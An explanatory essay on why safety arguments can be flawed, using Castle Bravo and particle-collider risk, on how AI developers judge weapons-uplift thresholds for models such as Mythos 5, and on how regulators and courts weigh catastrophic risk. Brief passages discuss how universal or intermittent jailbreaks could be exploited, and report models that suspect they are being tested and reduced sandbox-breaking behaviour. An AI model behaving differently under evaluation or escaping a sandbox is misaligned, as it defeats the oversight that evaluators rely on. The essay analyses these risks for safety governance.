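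A calculation error caused NASA to lose a spacecraft at Mars in 1999. Software from Lockheed Martin produced output in Imperial units, but the NASA software that received it was written for metric units. Some calculation errors stay hidden until conditions become extreme. Programmers used a standard search routine in Java for nine years before someone found a bug that appears only with very large lists.

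The chance that the whole argument is sound is

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

If the theory, model and calculation behind an argument have 99.9%, 99% and 99.5% chances of being right, the argument has about a 1.6% chance of containing a flaw. The model's chance of being right depends on whether the theory is right, because people build models from theories. Arithmetic errors are about equally likely either way.

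### Castle Bravo

Ord and colleagues chose the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test as their example of a model error. The United States carried out the test on 1 March 1954 at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Estimates of the expected yield range from 4 to 8 megatons, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives 6 to 7. The official figure for the actual yield is 15 megatons.

The bomb's fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. Neutrons turn one form of lithium, lithium-6, into tritium, which fuses readily with the heavy hydrogen. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, only 40% of the lithium was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, and in the usual account the designers assumed the lithium-7 was inert. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 into helium and tritium and release another neutron, so the lithium-7 made the explosion much larger.

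Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. They work at Los Alamos, which designed the bomb. They confirm that physicists knew little about the reaction at the time, and that the laboratory's figure for how often it occurs rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when Los Alamos scientists recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes, they found lithium-7 had contributed little to the yield. A colleague at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with that laboratory's own codes.

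Bates and Chadwick suspect that the original calculations were wrong about something else, perhaps how the bomb's materials behave under extreme pressure, and say that the cause may never be fully understood. Their paper does not set out the new calculations, so outsiders cannot check them. The work of two laboratories is still better evidence than the recollections and internal documents behind the older story. If Bates and Chadwick are right, Castle Bravo is still an example of model error, but nobody knows which part of the model was wrong.

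The yield was also not the main reason people were harmed. In *Castle Bravo*, a history published by the US Defense Department, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) conclude that inhabited atolls would have been contaminated even at the expected yield, because the size of the mushroom cloud depends only weakly on the power of the explosion. A 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud of similar size. They reject the government's public explanation, an unexpected change in the wind, because the forecast had been essentially correct. They also report that eleven days before the test, the designers told its scientific leaders that the maximum possible yield was about as large as the yield that occurred, though they did not expect it.

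The location was a more important factor. The bomb exploded on a coral reef and threw up heavy radioactive particles that soon fell back to the surface. Wellerstein (2013), in *Castle Bravo revisited*, points out that planners could have foreseen this from a 1952 test called Mike, also on a reef. Mike had produced a great deal of fallout, but many planners believed it had produced little, because the wind had carried the fallout over the open sea and people had apparently monitored radiation only on the islands.

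Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that about 665 islanders received excessive radiation. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) reports that American forces evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders, but did not reach the people of Rongelap, 110 miles from the explosion, until two days after the test. It also reports that fallout reached the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat 14 miles outside the official danger area. One of them died that September of a liver illness that radiation may have made worse. The danger area would have been a poor guide to safety anyway, because it was meant to keep foreign observers away.

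The United States paid Japan $2 million in compensation, and the international outcry helped lead to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout from all US tests might account for up to 1.6% of cancers among Marshallese people alive between 1948 and 1970, according to the National Security Archive. For the 82 most heavily exposed people, the projected share was 55%.

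### How often arguments fail

Nobody has counted the errors in a large sample of safety assessments, so Ord and colleagues looked for comparable work.

| Type of work | Reported error rate |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers later retracted | About 1 in 16,000 |
| The same, if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Drug doses in hospitals | 1% to 2% |
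| Statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | About 11% |
| Spreadsheets in everyday use | About 88% |

"Probing the Improbable" treats the retraction rate of scientific papers as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since journals do not retract every flawed paper. Based on error rates in hospitals, it suggests that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation is not unreasonable. Even a much lower rate adds up over a long argument. For example, the argument that uses supernovae to put an upper bound on the risk from the RHIC particle collider takes about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, which is far higher than the bound of 2 in a billion per year.

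These rates may overstate the chance of error in a safety report that many people have checked. A typical paper has a few referees, while the collider reports had determined critics looking for mistakes. Most of the statistical errors in the *Nature* and *British Medical Journal* sample came from rounding and copying, and an assessment with a wide safety margin can contain many such errors and still reach the right conclusion. Some retractions are for misconduct (38% in one sample), and biomedical papers may contain more errors than physics papers.

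Assessors of a new technology work on an unfamiliar problem, often under pressure to reach a reassuring answer. Johnson notes that the RHIC reviewers changed one of their bounds tenfold between versions. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety argument ignored the observer selection effect. By the 3/N rule, it would take 30,000 comparable reports without a serious flaw to show that the rate of such flaws is below 1 in 10,000, so a figure that low for a single report has to rest on judgement.

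### The risk if the argument is flawed

The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Tegmark and Bostrom's correction to the RHIC argument lowered the bound on the risk to 1 in a trillion per year, but at Bikini people were harmed because the fallout forecast was wrong.

Ord and colleagues calculated how low the chance of a catastrophe at the LHC would have to be if its safety report were flawed. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and 6.5 billion people were at risk, the overall chance of catastrophe had to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the report had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a chance that low without a substantial argument, and concluded that the report should not be the final word.

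Whether 0.15% is a bold estimate depends on what someone would believe without the report. The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* compares an election with a lottery. If a forecaster's flawed model gives a candidate a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, the reader should move back towards 50%. But someone who misunderstands a lottery with a billion players still has no reason to think a particular player's chance is much better than one in a billion.

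The collider lies between these cases. A dangerous strangelet would require four separate conditions. If the main safety argument failed and each condition had an independent 10% chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be 1 in 10,000, well below 0.15%. That seems a reasonable argument for a low value, but the 10% figures are guesses, and one mistake about strange matter could affect several of the conditions at once.

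Critics worry that this way of thinking would forbid everything, since any argument that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world might be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to cause such a disaster, so not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, and the expected losses cancel out. They accept that some chance of a flaw always remains, but say this can be tolerable if that chance, multiplied by the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed, is small enough for the stakes.

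Reflective Altruism's blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)* raises a related objection to arguments that assign a noticeable probability to an implausible catastrophe without much new evidence. Because people can almost always name more such catastrophes, the post argues that nobody should accept the probability without extensive argument. This is a fair demand to make of someone who simply declares that a flawed report would mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. It is less persuasive when physicists have already described a mechanism for the disaster, as they had for colliders, because the supposed danger of not running a collider has no comparable mechanism.

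Ord and colleagues also applied their reasoning to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take stated risks at face value. In their example, the stated risk is one in a billion, and their reasoning raises it to one in a million. A reader should then average the two figures with weights of 90% and 10%, which gives about one in 10 million, still a hundred times the stated risk.

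### Independent arguments and shared mistakes

A second argument for the same conclusion can greatly reduce the risk from flaws. In the first example, the argument had a 1% chance of being flawed. If a separate argument also has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the two chances are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. The overall risk falls from one in 91 million to about one in 900 million, close to the stated risk.

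Now suppose that the two arguments share an assumption with a 0.5% chance of being false, and that each has a further 0.5% chance of a flaw of its own. The chance that both fail is

0.5% + 99.5% × 0.5% × 0.5% ≈ 0.5%

Because the two arguments share an assumption, the chance that both are wrong is fifty times higher than if they were independent, and the overall risk is about one in 170 million. A third argument with the same assumption would hardly help. Reactors have the same problem with common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several pumps.

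Giddings and Mangano's work on black holes shows how a safety case can avoid depending on a single argument. The first argument is that small black holes should evaporate. If physicists have misunderstood the quantum principles behind that prediction, black holes should also keep their electric charge, and the second argument covers that case. The third, from dense stars, covers black holes that neither evaporate nor keep their charge. Ord and colleagues considered the three arguments together significantly stronger than any one of them alone.

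Repeated checking is less valuable if the checkers think alike. Johnson describes how a magnet unit for the LHC exploded during a test in 2007. The engineers had missed a simple balance of forces in the design, and four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had missed it too. If each review had an independent 80% chance of finding the mistake, all four would miss it only once in 625 cases. The reviewers more likely shared a blind spot. Biologists likewise counted 48 human chromosomes instead of 46 for more than 30 years.

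The lithium explanation of Castle Bravo spread in a similar way. It appeared in internal Los Alamos documents, popular histories and Ord and colleagues' own paper on hidden errors. Most of the writers were probably repeating one another, so finding the explanation in ten places would have been weaker confirmation than it might have seemed.

### Hostile review and testable predictions

To reduce bias, Ord and colleagues recommend Calogero's proposal that two teams, one objective and one hostile, repeatedly criticise each other's work and revise their models. They think such methods could often make errors several orders of magnitude less likely.

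It seems optimistic to expect a single hostile team to reduce a 1% chance of a flaw to 1 in 100,000. A team that found nine flaws in ten would reduce it only to 0.1%. Reaching 1 in 100,000 would take three such teams, each finding nine in ten of the flaws the earlier teams missed. Independent critics can also be hard to find. Johnson quotes CERN's claim that half the world's particle physicists come to the laboratory for their research, and cites an anthropologist who found that particle physicists form a close community. Outsiders may lack the knowledge to find a subtle error, but they can still ask why an assumption was made. Kent, a single persistent critic, led the RHIC reviewers to revise their report.

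Price argues that the two sides in such a dispute should face different burdens of proof, because wrongly dismissing a catastrophe does far more harm than wrongly taking one seriously. On this view, the hostile team only has to find a gap large enough to matter, without proving that a disaster will happen. The assessors then have to close that gap.

Assessors can also test their model on smaller, more frequent events. If a reactor model predicts how often pumps and valves fail, engineers can compare the prediction with maintenance records without waiting for a meltdown. This can reveal flaws in the model, but a correct prediction supports only the parts it tests. Scientists could have tested their ideas about fallout during the Mike test, more than a year before Castle Bravo, but they would have needed measurements at sea.

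Some catastrophes have no smaller version. A bubble of new vacuum would either never form or destroy everything it reached, so physicists cannot count minor cases. They can test only the facts the argument relies on, such as the number of cosmic rays and the energy of their collisions.

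## How AI developers judge weapons uplift

Before a developer releases a model, it has to turn test scores, small trials and experts' impressions into a yes-or-no verdict. Large developers do this with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which they say they will apply stronger protections. The evidence about weapons is usually mixed, so the verdict depends heavily on what a developer does when it cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

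### Stronger protections without proof of danger

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's threshold as the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not know whether the model had crossed this threshold. Opus 4 clearly outperformed the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some related tests, and some outside red-teamers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before.

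Anthropic could not rule out the need for stronger protections, so it adopted them while it continued to investigate. These protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), include tighter security around the model's weights and filters that check prompts and answers.

In July 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks, "High" for biological and chemical capability. The High level covers models that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and gave the rating as a precaution.

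Both companies had shifted the burden of proof by adopting a precautionary rule. Under such a rule, a developer adds protections unless evidence shows that a model is safe, rather than only when evidence shows that it is dangerous. In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to keep the weaker protections only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold.

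The case for precaution depends on how the harm that protections would prevent compares with their drawbacks. If the harm would be 1,000 times as bad as the drawbacks, the protections are worth having when there is more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that they will prevent it. A developer that waited for proof would wait far too long. Anthropic acknowledged that its own protections had drawbacks, since its filters would block some legitimate work and use extra computing power.

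A developer that adds protections as a precaution also has less reason to find out whether they were necessary. In June 2026 Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold for known weapons, and said it may analyse this question in less detail once the protections are in place. A precautionary rating therefore does not show that the model can help a novice make a weapon.

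### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic now has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons, defined in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026). Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has extra filters for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks some of these filters and is available only to vetted partners.

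A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic technical background.

A model has CB-2 capabilities if it can "functionally substitute" for the human expertise whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing novel chemical and biological weapons that could cause catastrophic harm. A model meets this test if it would let a well-resourced team carry out the whole process, from design to deployment, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

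Anthropic treats uncertainty about the two thresholds differently. It assumes that its most capable models have crossed CB-1 unless it finds compelling evidence that they have not, so it bases its assurance about known weapons on safeguards. It has so far concluded that no model has crossed CB-2, even when the evidence was close.

The safeguard argument for CB-1 also depends on an assumption in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic therefore worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any dangerous question. It had expected highly effective, publicly known ones to be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. By February it knew of none since May 2025, although it had taken longer than hoped to fix the jailbreaks that paid testers found.

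A jailbreak that works only occasionally could still matter. If it worked on one day in ten, someone with a 60-day project would have about six days to ask saved-up questions. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not be confident about a person who obtained a detailed plan in a single session.

### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5

In the same report, Anthropic's automated tests offered little support for its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 could not substantially help well-resourced groups with novel weapons. On questions about the creative engineering of harmless organisms, the model scored 0.60, while biologists with doctorates scored 0.14.

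The evidence for the verdict came mostly from studies with people. Experts with doctorates used the model to plan a difficult virology task, and their plans averaged 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic's criterion for ruling out the capability was an average of at least 1.8. Red-teamers found that the model sped up research but did not consistently produce new ideas. Anthropic also said it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most.

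Four months later, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold either, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The strongest piece of evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise about defending a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using AI models. After 16 hours, two of the three teams without a specialist had outperformed all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

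Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result fits that explanation, but the exercise was small. If specialist knowledge made no difference, teams without a specialist would take the top two places one time in five:

3/6 × 2/5 = 20%

A modest advantage for specialists could also have gone unnoticed with three teams on each side. All six teams used the model, so nobody measured how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

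Other results pointed towards CB-2. Dyno Therapeutics had given 57 skilled people a test of designing RNA sequences, and one of the model's eight attempts at it beat the best human design. Several red-teamers said the model did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for deciding that the model did not reach the CB-2 threshold. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and its strategic judgement was poor. For example, it sometimes carried out plans after identifying flaws in them, and it underestimated how errors accumulate over a long project. In another trial, five teams used the model to plan catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic added that models usually do worse in practice than on tests, and that getting the best results from them takes considerable expertise.

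These are reasonable grounds for thinking that the model could not replace a leading specialist, but they depend heavily on reviewers' opinions. Anthropic expected better tools and prompts to reduce some of the other weaknesses reviewers had found, such as invented citations. The company also could not test whether any of the biological designs would work.

Despite the verdict, Anthropic used broad filters to limit public access to Fable 5's biological abilities. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* argues that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. However, the company kept its existing ASL-3 security and conceded that a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of obtaining the unfiltered model's biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not think that such states were making this a priority.

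Anthropic described Mythos 5 as "near the border" of the threshold. That is not "sufficiently far away" from it, so a rule like the one in the 2025 policy would have required the next level of protection. Anthropic had replaced that policy in February 2026.

### "Significantly help" and "functionally substitute"

Anthropic rewrote the CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026, about two weeks before it released Mythos 5. The Next Web reports that the rewrite replaced "significantly help" with "functionally substitute".

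| | Earlier wording | Wording since 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | Moderately resourced groups, such as teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team |
| What the model must do | Significantly help them | Functionally substitute for scarce, world-leading expertise |
| Scale of harm | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Catastrophic |

In its policy's changelog, Anthropic says the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic described the revision as a clarification and not a substantive change.

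The old threshold was vague, because almost any good research tool "significantly helps" an expert. Evaluators can test for substitution more directly by comparing teams with and without a specialist, as they did in the crop exercise. The new wording is also broader in one respect, because the harm no longer has to exceed that of COVID-19.

Even so, the change seems to be more than a clarification. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, yet placed it below the threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have come close to conceding that the model had crossed the threshold, although it could still have argued that the resulting weapons would not be far worse than COVID-19.

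thezvi considers substitution a reasonable main scenario but objects that the new threshold looks at nothing else. A team that already has a leading specialist, for example, might still gain a great deal. Anthropic itself thought that Mythos 5 could probably speed up such a team's work on novel weapons and materially improve its chances of success.

thezvi also argues that a developer should need very strong reasons to relax a rule when a model is about to trigger it, since the purpose of a threshold is to commit the developer in advance. He does credit Anthropic with taking the danger seriously when it restricted Fable 5, and expects developers to act on an obvious risk whether or not a model technically crosses the line. If he is right, the protections matter more than the verdict, but outsiders lose a fixed standard for judging the company.

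### A review of the Mythos 5.1 verdict

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the next version, Mythos 5.1. Outside reviewers examined the published evidence and agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but they found several weaknesses in the assessment.

They were concerned that so few experts took part. The studies with human experts may have involved fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If all three had found no dangerous help, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar experts who would find some would still be 63%, by the same reasoning as the 3/N rule. A panel of three can therefore notice an obvious danger but cannot rule out one that half of all experts would recognise.

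The reviewers also thought that the RNA design test might understate the model's ability because it gave the model a smaller budget than people. People could spend two to three hours on the test. The model had two hours and up to one million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), which cost about $50. At the reviewers' assumed rate of $150 to $250 an hour for a scientist, the people's time was worth 6 to 15 times as much, although the reviewers estimated the gap at 2 to 10 times.

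Anthropic's results for Mythos 5 support this concern. The model improved on most measures when the company gave it 24 hours, twice as many tokens and eight earlier attempts to learn from. The earlier attempts may explain part of the gain, so a test that varied only the time and token budget would be more informative, and the reviewers asked Anthropic to publish one.

The reviewers were most worried about the lack of outside checking. Anthropic had given third parties a nearly final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess other risks, such as the model acting on its own, but disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks. This is a serious gap, because readers cannot check experts' impressions the way they can check a published test score. The reviewers also noted that Anthropic seemed to have introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since 28 May 2026.

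### Mythos 5.2 and the missing number

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and again concluded that its model was below CB-2. The system card, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes two 16-hour planning exercises, one on bacteriophages and one on rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it. The equivalent estimate for work done with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.

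The main evidence that the model had not reached CB-2 was that no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was also poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. thezvi agreed with the verdict but asked what result would have changed it. The Opus 4.6 report had at least stated how many critical failures would rule out the capability. Without such a figure, a developer can find reasons to call each improvement too small, even though several small improvements could together put a model past the threshold.

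Critics can check a developer's claim against a numerical threshold, though applying one still takes judgement. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for AI research if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. The company said its internal use of Mythos 5.2 had not doubled the pace. thezvi replied that the estimate was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28, so Anthropic could not rule out a doubling. The day after the release, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

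Tests of the newest models may also be harder to interpret. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. It has meanwhile reduced the number of biology requests that Fable blocks by about 40%, and says the safeguards are as robust as before.

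### Google DeepMind and open-weight models

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", with an alert threshold below each one so that the company has warning before a model reaches that level. In August 2025 the company judged that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it added protections while it continued its assessment.

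An alert threshold is set below the critical level, which gives the company time to respond before a model becomes dangerous. This safety margin is useful only if the tests can still distinguish between models. Once every new model crosses the alert threshold, the company needs other evidence to determine whether a model has reached the critical level.

Developers of open-weight models cannot rely on refusals or filters, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to make the larger one as dangerous as it could by training it further on biology and cybersecurity tasks. In tests, the modified model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" capability level.

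This is a much better test for an open-weight model than checking whether it refuses dangerous questions, because it imitates what an attacker could do. However, o3 had already outscored most of the expert virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test, so doing worse than o3 is only modestly reassuring. Attackers may also find better training data or methods after the release.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and concluded that it added little to the biological capabilities already available. But each developer can make this argument in turn. If ten successive releases each raised the best available capability by 5%, the total increase would be 63%.

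### Giving up the inability argument for cyberattacks

In September 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in the framework it adopted in 2025. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's assurance about cyberattacks using Astra therefore depends on safeguards.

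Developers can test for dangerous abilities more easily in cybersecurity than in biology, because they can let a model attack a practice system and see whether it gets in. Anthropic cannot safely build a dangerous organism to find out whether a model's design works. Anthropic's cyber tests can also be much larger than its biology tests. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws, although its training data may have included some of them.

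Anthropic still makes an inability argument at its own higher cyber threshold, which covers models that can conduct cyber operations "completely and autonomously" while developing new methods of attack. It says Mythos 5.2 does not meet this description. The companies define their levels differently, so their verdicts do not contradict each other. But knowing only that one model is "Critical" and another is below its developer's threshold is not enough to tell which is more dangerous.

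### What outside reviewers can see

An outside organisation can run its own tests on a model or check the developer's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation company Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Frontier Design had also run the crop exercise for Mythos 5. Outside testers can find evidence that the developer's staff might miss, but a tester that runs one exercise has not necessarily examined how the developer reached its verdict.

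SecureBio has published the terms on which it tests models. It asks for versions without safety filters and says publicly if its access was inadequate. It sometimes accepts payment from developers, but never payment that depends on the results. A developer sees the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but cannot have unfavourable findings removed. SecureBio also keeps some test questions secret to detect whether a model has trained on the others.

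These terms protect SecureBio's independence, but they do not give it access to the developer's own evidence. The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 verdict cited a SecureBio report on one of Anthropic's risk reports and suggested that an assessor should at least see all the unpublished data behind a verdict and be able to ask questions about it.

METR had some access of this kind when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI automating research, because Anthropic gave it unpublished material. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it could also draw on its earlier review of a different Anthropic report. For that review, METR had seen five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions.

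METR concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that the argument left out the danger that AI might greatly speed up research before it could fully automate the work.

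METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had tested the model itself, and in the months since the release nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a major field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It expected the company to revise the section.

The same approach would be harder to apply to a CB-2 verdict. METR could rely on its own tests and on what had happened since the release, but a lack of attacks soon after a release is little evidence about biological weapons, so a reviewer would depend more on the unpublished red-teaming notes and grading. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request such a review and approve the reviewers, but it did not request one for the August report.

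## What regulators and courts require

Anthropic wrote its own threshold for novel weapons, judged its own models against it, and reworded the threshold two weeks before a release. Regulators and courts can make some of these decisions instead of the developer. To do so, they must decide how much risk is acceptable and who has to prove what. The side that has to prove its case usually loses when the evidence is thin.

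### Three rules applied to one project

Suppose a laboratory wants to modify a virus to develop vaccines that would save 50 lives a year. An accident could start a pandemic that kills 20 million people. Experts give a 95% chance that the yearly risk of such an accident is 1 in 1 million, and a 5% chance that it is 1 in 10,000. The average risk is

95% × 1/1,000,000 + 5% × 1/10,000 ≈ 1/170,000

| Rule | Test | Result |
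|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on probability | Is the average risk below 1 in 100,000 a year? | Yes, so the work goes ahead |
| Balance of costs and benefits | Does the work save more than the 120 or so lives it can be expected to cost each year? | No, so the work stops |
| Precaution | Has the laboratory shown that the risk is not above 1 in 100,000? | No, so the work waits |

A regulator can apply a fixed limit without predicting benefits, and every applicant faces the same test. But the limit doesn't depend on how many people could die, so the project would still pass if the pandemic killed 2 billion people, even though the expected toll would then be about 12,000 lives a year. Kent's scaling of the British radioactive waste rules lowers the limit as the number of deaths rises, but the regulator then has to estimate the death toll as well.

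Balancing costs and benefits accounts for the stakes, but the result can depend on the least reliable number. If the experts gave the higher risk a 1% chance instead of 5%, the expected toll would fall to about 40 lives a year and the work would go ahead. Nobody has the evidence to tell 1% from 5%. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson writes that the formula "blows up" when a court applies it to a collider. If a judge treats the loss of the Earth as infinite, the expected loss outweighs any benefit at any probability above zero.

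The precautionary principle, as Johnson describes it, calls for guarding against a plausible threat without waiting for full proof of cause and effect. The strict version in the table requires the developer to prove safety. Anthropic applies something like it to known weapons but not to novel ones. The main objection is that refusal can also cause deaths. Stopping the vaccine work would cause 50 deaths a year, so a regulator could never get proof that refusing was harmless. The developer may also be unable to prove safety without running the experiment. Johnson gives the example of Hawking radiation. CERN once relied on it to argue that black holes would be harmless, and the LHC itself might be able to confirm it.

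### The reactor safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted fixed limits on the risk from nuclear plants in a 1986 policy statement, based on risks that people already face. For an average person living within about a mile of a plant, the chance that a reactor accident kills them promptly should be no more than 0.1% of their chance of dying in any other accident. For people within ten miles, the chance of a fatal cancer caused by the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the chance from all other causes. At American death rates of the time, these limits come to roughly 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year.

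Nobody can check such figures against experience, so the NRC also uses a simpler benchmark of no more than about one case of severe core damage per reactor every 10,000 years. If all of the roughly 90 American reactors were exactly at this limit, one would suffer such damage about once a century. By the 3/N rule, confirming that they meet the benchmark would take 30,000 reactor-years without such an accident. American reactors have run for far less time than that, so the NRC has to rely mainly on failure models.

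When estimates are uncertain, the NRC tells analysts to compare the mean with the goals and to report the range around it. Using the mean is more cautious than using the median when a few possible values are much worse than the rest. In the vaccine example, the median risk is 1 in 1 million and the mean is almost six times higher. But the mean reflects only the uncertainties that analysts have put into the model, so it doesn't account for a failure path that nobody thought of.

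The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not let a low calculated risk replace its other rules. Every plant needs a containment building, backup cooling and emergency plans, and meeting the NRC's safety goals is not a condition of a licence. The goals also leave out some harms, such as displacement. The accident at Fukushima caused no prompt deaths from radiation, but it forced more than 100,000 people from their homes.

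### The lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider

Colliders have no equivalent of the NRC's goals, and courts have been reluctant to set one. American judges do stop dangerous activities when the danger is familiar. In a 1946 case that Johnson cites, about coal mining beneath a railway, a federal appeals court said it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

A government experiment is harder to challenge in court. Johnson explains that sovereign immunity blocks most suits against US agencies unless Congress has waived it. The Federal Tort Claims Act waives it for some negligence, but not for an agency's discretionary decisions. Successful plaintiffs receive only money, and only after the harm, so the act offers no remedy for a catastrophe that kills everyone. The Administrative Procedure Act was written mainly for agencies that make rules and settle disputes. Congress passed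 both acts in 1946, before agencies ran experiments on this scale.

According to *The Black Hole Case*, CERN has immunity from legal process in Switzerland and France because it is an intergovernmental organisation. Some of its critics therefore sued governments that supported it. In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt American involvement in the Large Hadron Collider until the government had reviewed its safety and environmental effects. The judge dismissed the case that September for lack of jurisdiction, finding that American involvement was not a "major federal action" covered by the law on environmental reviews. The United States had paid less than a tenth of the collider's cost and did not control it.

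An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. It ruled that a speculative fear of future harm does not give someone the right to sue, and that the government's failure to write an environmental report would not, in any case, cause the destruction of the Earth.

In Germany, a woman asked the courts to make the government use its influence at CERN to stop the experiments until physicists had dispelled the safety concerns. She relied on the state's constitutional duty to protect life. The Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear her complaint in February 2010. It said she had not given a coherent account of how the disaster could happen, and that general mistrust of established physics was not enough. The size of the feared harm did not excuse her from giving one, the court reasoned, because otherwise anyone could stop any research by predicting a large enough catastrophe. A higher administrative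 court in Münster rejected her full claim in 2012.

The American and German courts both left the burden of proof with the person who feared the disaster. The American judges decided only who may sue and over what, so their rulings are not evidence about the collider's safety. The German court came closer to addressing the danger itself. It required a definite mechanism for the disaster, which is reasonable and answers the worry that precaution could forbid everything. But it also expected objections to meet the scientific standard of particle physics, and most people who can meet that standard work with CERN or know people who do.

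### Judging the assessors

Johnson argues in *The Black Hole Case* that courts can do better, even though judges cannot check the physics. He proposes that they examine the people who made the assessment and how they worked. A judge would consider whether the underlying theory might be defective, the scientific work faulty, or the assessors credulous, neglectful, biased or subject to outside influence.

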